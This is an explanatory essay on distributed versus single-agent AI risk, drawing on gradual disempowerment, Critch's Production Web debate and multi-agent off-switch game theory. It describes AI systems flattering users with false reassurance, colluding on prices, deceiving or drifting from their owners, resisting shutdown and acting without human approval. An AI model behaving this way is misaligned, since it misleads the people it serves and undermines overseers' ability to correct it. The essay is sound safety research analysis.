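# Interventions for distributed and single-agent AI risk: how priorities change when danger lies in networks

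## Two accounts of where AI risk lies

Much of the research on how AI could do severe harm, and how to prevent it, deals with a single system. In this account, a company trains a powerful AI model, the model pursues something its makers did not intend, and people lose control of it. Other researchers study how many AI systems, firms and governments affect one another, and describe how these interactions could lead to disaster even if no single system goes wrong. The two accounts lead to different kinds of work, which compete for the same researchers and money.

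Single-agent risk is the risk that one AI system, or copies acting as one, causes catastrophe through its own goals or errors. As a small-scale example, suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI assistant whether the accounts balance. The assistant has learned in training that reassuring answers earn approval, so it says yes and gives a convincing explanation, even though it has the information to tell that the accounts don't balance. One system is at fault, and retraining or replacing it would solve the problem.

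Distributed-agency risk is the risk that harm arises from many interacting AI systems, people and institutions, with no single one of them responsible for the outcome. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If every diner's assistant does this, the restaurants are fully booked but half empty in the evening, even though each assistant has done what its user wanted.

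Asking whether a single change could have prevented a harm separates the two fairly well. This test comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. The paper uses the term "structural risks" for harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The restaurant problem counts as structural because fixing one assistant frees a few tables and leaves the rest as they were. Shah and colleagues add that real cases often mix several kinds of risk, so the test is better at sorting causes than whole events.

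### Work on individual models

A model-level measure is an intervention on one AI system, such as training, testing or monitoring it. Most such work serves alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Shah and colleagues describe two lines of defence. The first is to train the model towards the behaviour developers want, using AI systems to help judge work that people struggle to judge because it is beyond their own ability. The second is control, which uses limits and monitoring to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is not aligned. Developers borrow from computer security and treat the model like an employee they do not fully trust, with restricted access and regular checks. Capability tests show whether a model could do serious damage, and interpretability research studies what happens inside it. These measures are mainly meant to address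 the risk that a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent.

Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their plan. They argue that an AI developer can do little about these risks alone, because each tends to need its own remedy and often new norms or institutions. They think the plan could still help somewhat, because if developers can reliably train a model towards any target, governments can regulate by requiring behaviour that would be hard to write down as an exact rule.

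The wider field has since moved some way towards the second account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. An earlier edition grouped safety research under risk assessment, development and control. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience, on the grounds that the growing number of incidents shows prevention alone is not enough. A companion report covers AI agents, which are AI systems that complete tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or spending money. It concludes that no single actor can make these agents reliable and secure, and that practices for groups of agents are among the least mature.

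### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the most ambitious version of the second account. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. Each step of the argument can be doubted separately.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems openly when they vote, choose what to buy, strike or boycott. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives them an incentive to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this second, less visible mechanism may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without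 it.

Their example is a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because many farmers, hauliers and baristas find the work worthwhile, and the customer has money mainly from doing paid work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and pay for labour about 60%, so most transactions depend on people both as buyers and as workers. States also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Even in culture there has been some limit on harm, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. The political and economic part of this is called human leverage, which is the power people have over firms and states that need their work, taxes, spending, votes or consent.

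The next step in the argument is that AI removes this need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, but AI may come to compete with people in nearly all mental work. Firms then face pressure to delegate, which means handing tasks or decisions to AI systems in ways that may be easy or hard to reverse. A company that keeps a person in every decision may lose to a rival that does not, and governments face the same pressure from each other. As wages shrink, workers have less spending power, strikes become less of a threat, and the state has less interest in a productive population. Elections may continue, but voters would have much less leverage over the state.

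This can happen even when every AI system follows its instructions. A firm's system may raise profits and a ministry's may cut costs, as instructed, while the economy and the state still drift away from what people want. Where existing incentives already reward harm, capable AI follows them more effectively. The drift can also spread, because the wealthy can buy political influence and use it to protect their wealth. Trying to repair the economy through the state, or the reverse, may only shift the burden. In the mildest case, people stay rich but lose their influence over major decisions. In the most severe, they cannot afford land, energy or food, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe.

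The paper is an argument, with no experiment or forecast model of its own, and the version in the proceedings of a major machine-learning conference, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), is a position paper. The best historical support is for the part about the state. Governments that live on oil revenue and tax their citizens lightly tend to be less accountable to them, as the theory predicts when a state needs its people less. There is less evidence for the later steps, in which the systems make each other worse and nobody manages to correct course.

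Critics question those later steps. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online commentary, puts the risk at about a tenth of that from extreme concentration of power or from misaligned AI. The figure is a guess, but the commentary gives useful reasons for it. People are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to aligned AI could turn out well, and society might deal with the problems as they appear. One could add that anyone with a trustworthy AI adviser could ask it where a policy will lead.

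*Also very rough response*, a reply, argues that the dispute depends largely on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does what its developer wants and approves, the convincing versions of the argument don't require misalignment, because a perfectly obedient system serves the firm that runs it regardless of what happens to everyone else. If it means something closer to carrying out the considered wishes of humanity as a whole, solving alignment would remove most of the danger. Developers work mainly on the narrower goal, so the reply seems right on this point. It does not refute the point about advisers, though good advice helps only people who still have the power to act on it.

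*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a different weakness, the assumption that technical progress will continue uninterrupted. This matters for the middle of the argument because people would keep some of their leverage if AI stalled while they were still needed for some essential share of the work.

Kulveit and colleagues propose four classes of intervention:

- Measuring the loss of influence, with indicators for the economy, culture and politics, so that people can notice the drift while they can still respond.
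- Limiting AI influence, through rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and social norms against systems that answer to nobody.
- Strengthening human influence, for example through faster and more representative democratic processes, laws that people can still understand, and AI delegates that speak faithfully for the people they represent.
- System-wide alignment, which applies the idea of alignment to an economy or a state. This is mostly a call for basic research into how a civilisation of people and AI systems could keep serving people.

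They acknowledge that limits on AI sacrifice some of its economic value, and that the more value is lost, the stronger the incentive to evade the limit. Countries that hold back may also fall behind those that do not. They therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. They write of the programme as a whole that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment". The four classes are best read as a research agenda, and only the second and third contain much that a legislature could pass.

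### What goes wrong when AI systems interact

Kulveit and colleagues study what happens to people, while Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, study how AI systems behave when they interact with each other. Hammond's group sorts the failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to reach it together. To demonstrate this, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes before this training and in 31 of 40 after it. The models were old (GPT-3.5) and the researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the result doesn't estimate how often this would happen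 on real roads. But it does show that two systems can block an emergency vehicle even when each follows a sensible rule.

Conflict, in their broad sense, covers any case where agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. This includes wars, lawsuits and overuse of a shared resource. In a benchmark called GovSim, groups of language models had to share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but the incentive to take more than one's share does not come from a lack of skill.

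Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms others or defeats the purpose of keeping them separate. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices to rivals and market conditions. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally. This evidence is indirect, because it is based on margins and not on any record of an agreement, but it comes from a real market and concerns quite simple programs. A more recent case involves a far more capable system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in a simulation. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that the model had proposed common price levels to rival agents.

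The petrol example also shows why Hammond and colleagues begin their safety advice with "Alignment is Not Enough". Each program served its owner well, and a program better aligned with its owner might have kept prices even higher. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating, but warn that conflict and collusion could worsen as the systems become more capable.

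*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that common standards and good error handling can reduce miscoordination, while conflict and collusion follow from what the agents stand to gain. It also claims that under some conditions agents will drift into harmful behaviour whatever their safety training. That holds for an agent that only maximises its own payoff. Finding out whether it holds for a language model trained to refuse price-fixing requires experiments with several agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of existing tests, warns that safety tests on single agents cannot predict such effects.

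### Two problems under one name

Distributed-agency risk therefore includes two problems that are easy to confuse: AI systems may interact badly with each other, and people may lose influence over the institutions they live under. Either can happen without the other. German motorists, for example, paid more for petrol but kept their jobs and votes. Conversely, a single well-behaved model sold to every employer could strip workers of their leverage even if it never exchanged a message with another AI system.

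Speed does not cleanly separate the two accounts. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) observe that interacting systems can cause a sudden blackout in an electricity grid or slowly weaken a society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also splits gradual disempowerment between two categories. It lists loss of control among the malfunctions of AI systems, and effects on jobs and human autonomy among systemic risks, although Kulveit and colleagues describe such effects leading to something very like loss of control.

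The two problems differ more clearly in their remedies. Both need network-level measures, which change the rules, incentives or links among AI systems, people and institutions. For badly interacting systems, these include shared protocols, tests with several agents at once, ways to identify an agent and its owner, and competition law that covers software. These measures don't give displaced workers any bargaining power. For lost influence, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the work after the technology is developed, in how society adopts AI and whether people's material needs are met. Some scenarios need both sets of remedies. One example is what the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls "agent-agnostic processes", which continue regardless of which firm or machine fills a given role.

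Three questions help decide what a particular case calls for. The first is whether the harm would remain even if model-level work succeeded completely. If it would, better training cannot be the whole answer. The second is what a network-level measure would add, and whether it would address the way the systems interact or the influence people have lost. The third is who would have to act. One company can retrain its own model, but changing the rules of a market takes a regulator or an agreement among competitors, and a limit on AI that slows a country's growth may not last unless rival countries adopt it too.

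## The Production Web: would aligning every system be enough?

Andrew Critch wrote the story of the Production Web to show how AI could end human life without any one system, company or person being the main cause. It appeared in the online essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) and started an argument about whether the harm would remain if every AI system were aligned. The story is fiction, so it is not evidence of how likely such a disaster is, but it is specific enough for critics to ask what each company's software is doing at each step.

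### The story and its variants

In version 1a, AI researchers publish a new method that combines language processing with planning, and rival technology companies use it to build software for managers. The software analyzes a company's cash flow, working routines and internal messages, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them and even settle some disputes. It then replaces managers, including some chief executives, in nearly every industry, and companies that hold back from adopting it fall behind their competitors.

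The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster than the others, so they increasingly trade among themselves. This group, the production web, includes companies in materials, construction, property, utilities and robotic manufacturing, which together can supply everything the group needs. One company in the web adapts the software to do engineering, including improving the software itself. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, with generous severance pay.

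People benefit from this at first because goods and services are plentiful and very cheap. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the records they need to track what is happening. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Courts do little to help because antitrust law mainly covers harm to consumers, who are enjoying low prices. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but the machines don't, slowly run out.

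Critch then changes the details. In version 1b, the software replaces engineers first, including some chief technology officers, and managers later. In version 1c, managers go first again, but some banks automate themselves and keep up with the companies. Governments also do better, demanding regular reports on what the companies spend and how this benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. By the time citizens ask for a shutdown, it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. A much faster version, 1d, begins with automated trading organisations that strike deals with almost every major company within 150 days. In all four versions, people lose control and go extinct.

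### Processes that continue whoever carries them out

Critch calls what the versions have in common a "robust agent-agnostic process". Such a process involves many agents, and it matters little which agent performs which step. It tends to continue even if someone interferes with one of them.

Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the route, but different friends may take the front along the way. He adds that someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade that friend to leave it.

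In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Companies that automate faster grow and slower ones shrink, whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, so an observer can predict the general direction without knowing the order of events. Critch warns against treating the process as an agent, and he doesn't think all such processes are bad. For example, organisations that run hazardous operations with very few accidents rely on routines that keep working when individual staff change.

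He offers two explanations of the disaster:

- The agent-focused explanation is that many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part and none being mainly responsible. It suggests giving all the agents strong preferences against pushing people aside or wiping them out.
- The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure gradually excluded people from control, and then from existence. It suggests reducing this pressure to a tolerable level and introducing ways of dealing with one another that are demonstrably more cooperative.

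Critch compares these to describing a body through chemistry or through biology. He calls both interventions valuable and "arguably necessary". The first is largely model-level work, and the second is a network-level measure. He is less definite about the second, and says people still need to work out how much pressure is tolerable in a given industry and what would convince companies that a new arrangement was more cooperative.

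### Christiano's objection

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued in a comment on the essay that the software in the story isn't aligned with its own users and owners, so this is a familiar kind of alignment failure. Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, developed this objection by going through the story almost line by line.

He pointed out that a company run by aligned AI would also automate fully, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as possible. Competition can therefore explain why companies produce and reinvest so much, but not what they do with the proceeds. People already make many things as a means to something else, and most of that production eventually leads to things people want. Shareholders would end up with nothing only if something stopped the company from passing on what it earns.

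Christiano asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't discuss the situation with the board, since it would also want to avoid the coming disaster and might need human help. He also asked why the machines could still get electricity and new factories at the end of the story when nobody could get food. Aligned systems would presumably put as much effort into food. If aligned executives had handed control to unaligned ones, that would be an alignment failure. If helping people had become too expensive for any company to survive, he wanted to know exactly what the expense was. He concluded that the story is dangerous to the extent that its systems are misaligned.

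The wording of the story supports him. Critch describes the companies' true objectives as "large and opaque networks of parameters" that training had tuned towards productive business practices, which is close to a standard description of a misaligned system.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets regularly with its board, which keeps it closer to what the board wants. The board then decides the meetings slow the company down and tells the system to manage without them. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to stop doing this. Each system has followed its instructions, but the boards fail to reach an agreement with each other, which antitrust law makes harder.

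He also warned against rounding "very well aligned" up to "aligned". If a system keeps 99.99% of its alignment at each of a million steps, it ends with almost none, because 0.9999 to the millionth power is practically zero. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on errors accumulating and nobody correcting them.

Christiano was not persuaded. He considers it a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps the board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants. He takes the same view of a system that behaves well only when somebody can check, while understanding that its actions will lead to that person's death.

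Some of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Another participant suggested a more practical distinction, based on how much work the meetings would take. If a small team could correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned and the board has been reckless. If correcting it would take a large part of the effort that went into training it, the company never had an aligned system.

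### One decision by one automated company

One decision shows where each of them is right. Suppose a company that makes building materials has an automated chief executive. A customer offers the company a contract for a new plant, which would draw water from an aquifer supplying local farms and a town. The offer expires in an hour, but the board doesn't meet until Thursday.

The system can sign deals without asking the board because the board gave it permission last year, when rivals began to close deals within minutes. The system warned board members that this would lead to some decisions they wouldn't like. None of this requires a misaligned system. People chose to give it that permission under competitive pressure, as Critch says.

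The system now predicts that the plant would drain the aquifer within ten years. If it couldn't predict this, the company's problem would be a lack of competence rather than misalignment. Suppose it is right about the aquifer and also correctly predicts that the board would be unhappy about the water.

If an aligned system turns the contract down, a rival will accept it and the aquifer will run dry anyway. Refusing would cost the shareholders money without saving any water, so the system might well sign. Critch's account is most convincing in this case, because an obedient and well-informed system contributes to real damage.

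But after it signs, the system can still tell the board what it has done, what will happen to the water, and that its rivals are in the same position. It can also propose that the companies jointly ask the government to limit pumping. This takes a few minutes and loses no contracts. By cancelling the meetings, the board gave up its chance to approve decisions in advance, but it didn't ask the system to keep quiet afterwards. Christiano is right that a system is failing its owners if it hides the problem because the board would dislike the news.

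The company can compete for the contract and still pay dividends, or change course if its shareholders vote for it. For the companies to stop benefiting people at all, as they do at the end of Critch's story, the systems would have to refuse or deceive their owners, or the owners would have to sign away their claims. Critch's essay doesn't explain why either would happen.

The aquifer may still run dry. One commenter observed that a company can raise the value of its shares while harming its shareholders, such as by poisoning the place where they live. Here, a shareholder might live in the town, and many of the farmers will own no shares. Whether alignment is enough therefore depends on three separate claims about what must be given up for it, whom it serves, and whether it would help people coordinate.

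### Whether alignment makes a company less competitive

If caring about people puts a company at a disadvantage, competition could remove the companies that care. Christiano thought the disadvantage would be tiny. In his example, owners on average reinvest 99% of their returns, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

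A simple formula gives an even smaller loss. If everyone earns the same rate of return, the owner's share of the economy is multiplied by G^(s/m − 1), where G is the factor by which the economy grows, s is the fraction of returns the owner reinvests and m is the average fraction reinvested. With Christiano's numbers this is 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 0.69, so the owner loses a little less than a third of their share.

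The result depends heavily on the owner saving nearly everything. Christiano puts the world's current saving rate at about 25%. An owner who kept saving 25% while the average rate rose to 99% would be about ten times richer after the same growth, but would hold only a thousandth of their original share of the economy. Such owners would live well but have very little influence, much like people in the mildest outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They could avoid this loss of influence by saving more, or by taxing those who save the most.

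Critch had a different disadvantage in mind. He imagined two societies that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group comes to value efficiency above everything else, too gradually to alarm the leaders. The group makes its society more productive, and the other society copies it to keep up. Christiano asked why this group would do better than people who care about human welfare and also invest for the future. He found no answer that didn't rely on the group using less well-aligned AI, and Critch's replies don't really supply one.

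A similar exchange took place after Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in 2025. A defender of the paper proposed a simple model with two competing teams of people and AI systems. One team asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other asks for the same, but on condition that its people stay in charge. The more powerful team survives, and the defender predicted that this would be the first team.

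Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the second team's AI can seek power in exactly the same way while leaving its people to decide what to do with the gains. He then worked out a case in which alignment does slow a company down. Two companies compete and the winner takes everything. The careful company is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind the careless one to three months ahead. If alignment takes no extra time, the careful company wins half the time. Now suppose it must spend an extra month on alignment, with a 50% chance of success. It then needs a lead of more than a month, which has a one-in-three chance, and the alignment work must also succeed, so its chance of winning with an aligned system is one in six.

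That is three times worse than before, but Greenblatt thinks the careful company would face this disadvantage only once, because its aligned systems would then help to align their successors. The defender expects the disadvantage to recur. Checking that a system is aligned could remain expensive, and companies that skip the check would release their products sooner. A perfectly obedient system might also offer to build a successor that would win the competition but had only a 90% chance of being aligned, and its owners might accept. If they accepted seven such offers, the chance that every successor was aligned would be below half.

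Nobody in either exchange had measurements of the burden alignment puts on companies. If it is a single delay, research that makes alignment easier would solve most of this problem. If it recurs with every new model, a rule requiring all competitors to run the same checks would add something no company could achieve alone.

### Whom aligned systems would serve

Even if every company could easily align its AI system, the system would serve the people who control the company. Several critics of Kulveit and colleagues accept this, and argue that it would concentrate power in a few people rather than take it from everyone. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, expects companies run by AI to pass most of their surplus to shareholders, as companies do now. He asked for a simple scenario, plausible at every step, in which power ends up with AI systems whose values no human shares. He wanted to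 know how the shareholders lose their purchasing power, and why no politician wins an election by promising to feed people. Christiano had found the same explanation missing from the Production Web four years earlier.

One of the paper's authors agreed with much of this, and with Roger's view that total disempowerment is less likely as long as AI systems are reasonably honest, there is no world war and AI systems don't gain rights. But he could imagine serious disempowerment even if none of these conditions failed completely, and he expected the limit on AI rights to weaken first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this possibility more seriously. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), he predicts that many people will deliberately set up AI systems that act for themselves and have no owner in practice, because such systems will be more efficient. If he is right, the argument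 about shareholders will apply to a shrinking part of the economy.

The critics' version offers little comfort to people without shares. A commenter compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month on labor. One pays a person $5,000 and spends the rest on five AI workers, while the other runs ten AI workers. The commenter's point was that investors would choose the second. Greenblatt accepted that most people could lose their jobs quickly, but thought keeping them alive would be cheap because he estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of world GDP. The commenter replied that maintaining everyone's current standard of living would cost nearly as much as today's entire GDP, although growth would make this easier to afford.

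In the discussion of Mowshowitz's review, one of the paper's authors compared the future to a forest of monkeys beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely work for them. But others in the city keep growing richer and bidding up the price of land, so even monkeys with loyal representatives and investments eventually have to sell the forest. The author admitted that the comparison is complicated, and it assumes that the monkeys' investments grow more slowly than the price of land. But it explains why an aligned representative is worth less to someone who has little to bargain with.

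This is the easiest of the three claims to accept. In the aquifer example, training the company's system better would not help farmers without shares. They would need something from outside the company, such as water rights, a tax on its profits or a vote that still counts.

### Whether aligned advisers would warn people in time

In 2021, the researcher Carl Shulman argued more hopefully that people with honest and capable AI advisers would see a disaster coming and agree to prevent it. Powerful governments already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and have so far avoided a nuclear war. If they learned from their own AI systems that unregulated competition would kill everyone, including their leaders, a handful of governments could force a slowdown. They would be acting in their own interest, and they would be few enough to negotiate. Shulman added that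 this could change if AI allowed small firms and countries to match the major powers before those powers could stop them.

Critch was less confident. His personal guess was that there was at least a 10% chance this century of two or more cultures abandoning control of AI in a race that ended in extinction, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

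Another participant described how good advice could fail. In this scenario, two governments hand military decisions to AI systems that are loyal but worse at bargaining than anyone realises. The systems commit to automatic retaliation and sincerely assure their governments that this is safe. Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would give complete and irreversible control to systems unable to forecast the resulting war. The reply was that leaders might trust a system with war because it had done well at everything else.

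In 2025 Greenblatt, citing Kosoy and Christiano, raised the argument about advisers against Kulveit and colleagues. He expects people to ask AI systems where different ways of running a company or a country would lead, and to reject any that would leave them powerless. He thinks this doesn't require much cooperation, because shareholders, board members and politicians would each act on such a warning to keep their own power.

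Defenders of the paper answered that leaders already spend much of their time serving the institutions they are supposed to direct. They also argued that competition would leave companies no time to wait for people to deliberate. Greenblatt replied that he meant asking for advice at all, not approving every decision. The aquifer example supports him, since a warning after the contract is signed costs the company almost nothing.

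A better objection is that the advisers may not be allowed to speak freely, because today's AI systems follow rules set by their developers and are not simply aligned with the person using them. One defender imagined an assistant that confirms its user is losing influence and that the government needs radical reform, but declines to help achieve that reform. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, has since argued that governments are unlikely to let citizens have the most powerful systems, and that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they have with world wars.

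People may also prefer not to hear the advice or think about the problem, and an obedient system will respect that. The researcher Steven Byrnes suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": an AI system that satisfies the preferences of unwise people doesn't make them any wiser. Developers could train systems to press unwelcome warnings on users, but users would then have less control over the systems. Others replied that people who ignore good advice would lose influence to people who take it, but humans would stay in control. One commenter thought that if only 1% of people listened, human influence over the future might fall a hundredfold.

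The clearest and most cautious statement from the paper's side comes from the same discussion of Mowshowitz's review. The author who made the monkey comparison wrote that even fully aligned personal representatives won't necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour, though he was "not certain about this". He thought it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent together. He gave the example of small states in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might compete to make threats that nobody can withdraw. A weaker state might also refuse a complicated settlement for fear of losing its power later.

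Mowshowitz, one of the most pessimistic writers on this subject, still thinks that asking an aligned and more intelligent AI for a solution could work as a fallback. He worries that people will take irreversible steps before they ask, such as making very powerful systems available to everyone.

Another commenter proposed building corrigible systems, which wait for human approval and accept being switched off or corrected. In this commenter's strong version, the system works like an extension of its user and has no separate aims, so power would stay with the user however much work the system did. The commenter admitted that this is a concept, far from a technical plan. Corrigible systems would address the part of the Production Web in which companies escape their owners' control, but the owners would still have to agree among themselves about the aquifer.

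## The multi-agent off-switch game: when safe agents make an unsafe group

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) uses game theory to show that two corrigible AI agents can each wait for human approval when alone, yet both act without it when they have to account for each other. It extends an older model of one agent and one person.

### One agent and its off switch

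*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines why an AI agent would let a person switch it off. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason not to, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the paper's model, the agent wants whatever the person wants but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action and can go ahead, switch itself off, or tell the person about the action and wait for an answer.

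Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth -10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, a person who knows the true value will approve a good action and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The agent gains by keeping the off switch because it learns from the person's decision whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than going ahead or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

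People make mistakes, though. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, because the car is better able to decide what to do. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes an agent's choice of whether to defer to a person as a comparison between its confidence in its own decision and its confidence in the person's.

Agrawal and colleagues worked out exactly where an agent stops waiting, for one kind of belief and one kind of human error. The agent's belief about the value of the action follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and variance s². The person approves an action of value u with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/b)), where b measures how irrational the person is. When b is close to zero they almost always decide correctly, and when b is very large they might as well toss a coin. The agent waits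 if and only if

|m| ≤ s²/(2b)

where |m| is the size of m, ignoring its sign. If m is above this limit, the agent goes ahead without asking. If m is equally far below zero, it switches itself off.

With s = 1 and b = 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects the action to be worth 0.4 waits, while one that expects 0.6 goes ahead. If the person is less reliable, with b = 2, the limit falls to 0.25 and neither agent waits. If b stays at 1 but the agents are less sure of their estimates, with s = 2, the limit rises to 2 and both wait.

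Designers can't just make every agent very unsure of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent that is too uncertain does less useful work, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the agent can learn what the person wants only from the person's answer. If it had another source, it might do better to disable the switch and find out for itself before deciding. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a later result in which private information leads even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

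### Two countries and a cyber threat

In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues described two countries that each use an AI system to respond to cyber threats. Both systems detect a serious weakness in the world's undersea cables. Each system can act immediately, wait for its government's approval, or switch itself off. Acting first protects a country's own infrastructure and puts the other country at a disadvantage. If both act immediately, their responses interfere with each other. If both wait, the governments can coordinate, which is best for everyone.

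The table shows the payoffs, with country A's first in each pair.

| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **A is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

A test of A's system alone would use only the last column. Waiting gives 5 and acting gives 4, so the system waits and passes. B's system passes too. If A's system expects B's system to wait, waiting gives 6 and acting gives 4, so it still waits. But if it expects B's system to act, waiting gives 2 and acting gives 3, so it acts.

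It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both systems to act, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. It is also an equilibrium for both to wait, which gives each country twice as much, but nothing in the game guarantees that outcome. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if waiting is an equilibrium for all its members and no equilibrium includes an agent that would rather act or switch itself off. These two systems fail this test because both acting is an equilibrium.

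Agrawal and colleagues invented the payoffs to illustrate the idea, so the example doesn't show how often real governments would face this situation. It also falls outside their formal model, in which one person oversees both agents.

### What would get both systems to wait

The paper doesn't calculate how strong an intervention would need to be, but we can work it out from the paper's payoffs. Let p be the probability that the other system waits rather than acts. Waiting is worth 6p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 4p, and acting is worth 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p. Waiting is therefore better when p is above 1/3.

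The governments therefore don't need to be certain that the other's system will wait. If A thinks there is a 20% chance that B's system will wait, A's system acts. If inspectors can raise that estimate to 50%, for example by confirming that B's system needs a human signature, A's system waits. This assurance is a network-level measure because it changes what the two sides know about each other without changing either model.

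A penalty for acting without approval would also work. If the penalty is above 1, acting against a system that also acts gives less than 2, so waiting is always better and the bad equilibrium disappears. The expected penalty is what matters, so if the authorities enforce it only half the time, it must be above 2. A smaller penalty would not remove the bad equilibrium, but it would make assurance easier. For example, a penalty of 0.5, if always enforced, lowers the required value of p from 1/3 to 1/6. A market regulator might take the penalty from a deposit, but two rival countries have no regulator above them.

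The third possibility is to train both systems to wait whatever the other does. This is a model-level measure. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a way to build deference into an agent's objectives. The design ranks the objectives by priority and doesn't rely on the agent being unsure what people want. A system that always puts deference first would wait even when the payoff was 3 for acting and 2 for waiting.

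A country that trained its system to wait would still bear the cost if the rival acted, so each government would want the other to do the same and prove it. With the payoffs in the table, one country could train its system this way first. If the rival was convinced that the first country's system would wait, it would do better by waiting too. An agreement that both sides could check would protect the first country if the rival wasn't convinced.

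All this depends on how much a country gains by acting while the other waits. Suppose it gets 7 instead of 4. Each system would still wait if the other was off, but otherwise acting would be better whether the other waited or acted, so assurance that the rival would wait would be useless. A penalty above 1 would still work. So would training both systems to wait, but each government could gain by secretly retraining its own, so the agreement would need much stricter monitoring.

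### When waiting carries over to a group

The formal model leaves out the rivalry. One person oversees both agents, and all three receive the same payoff. The agents may still disagree about what that payoff will be.

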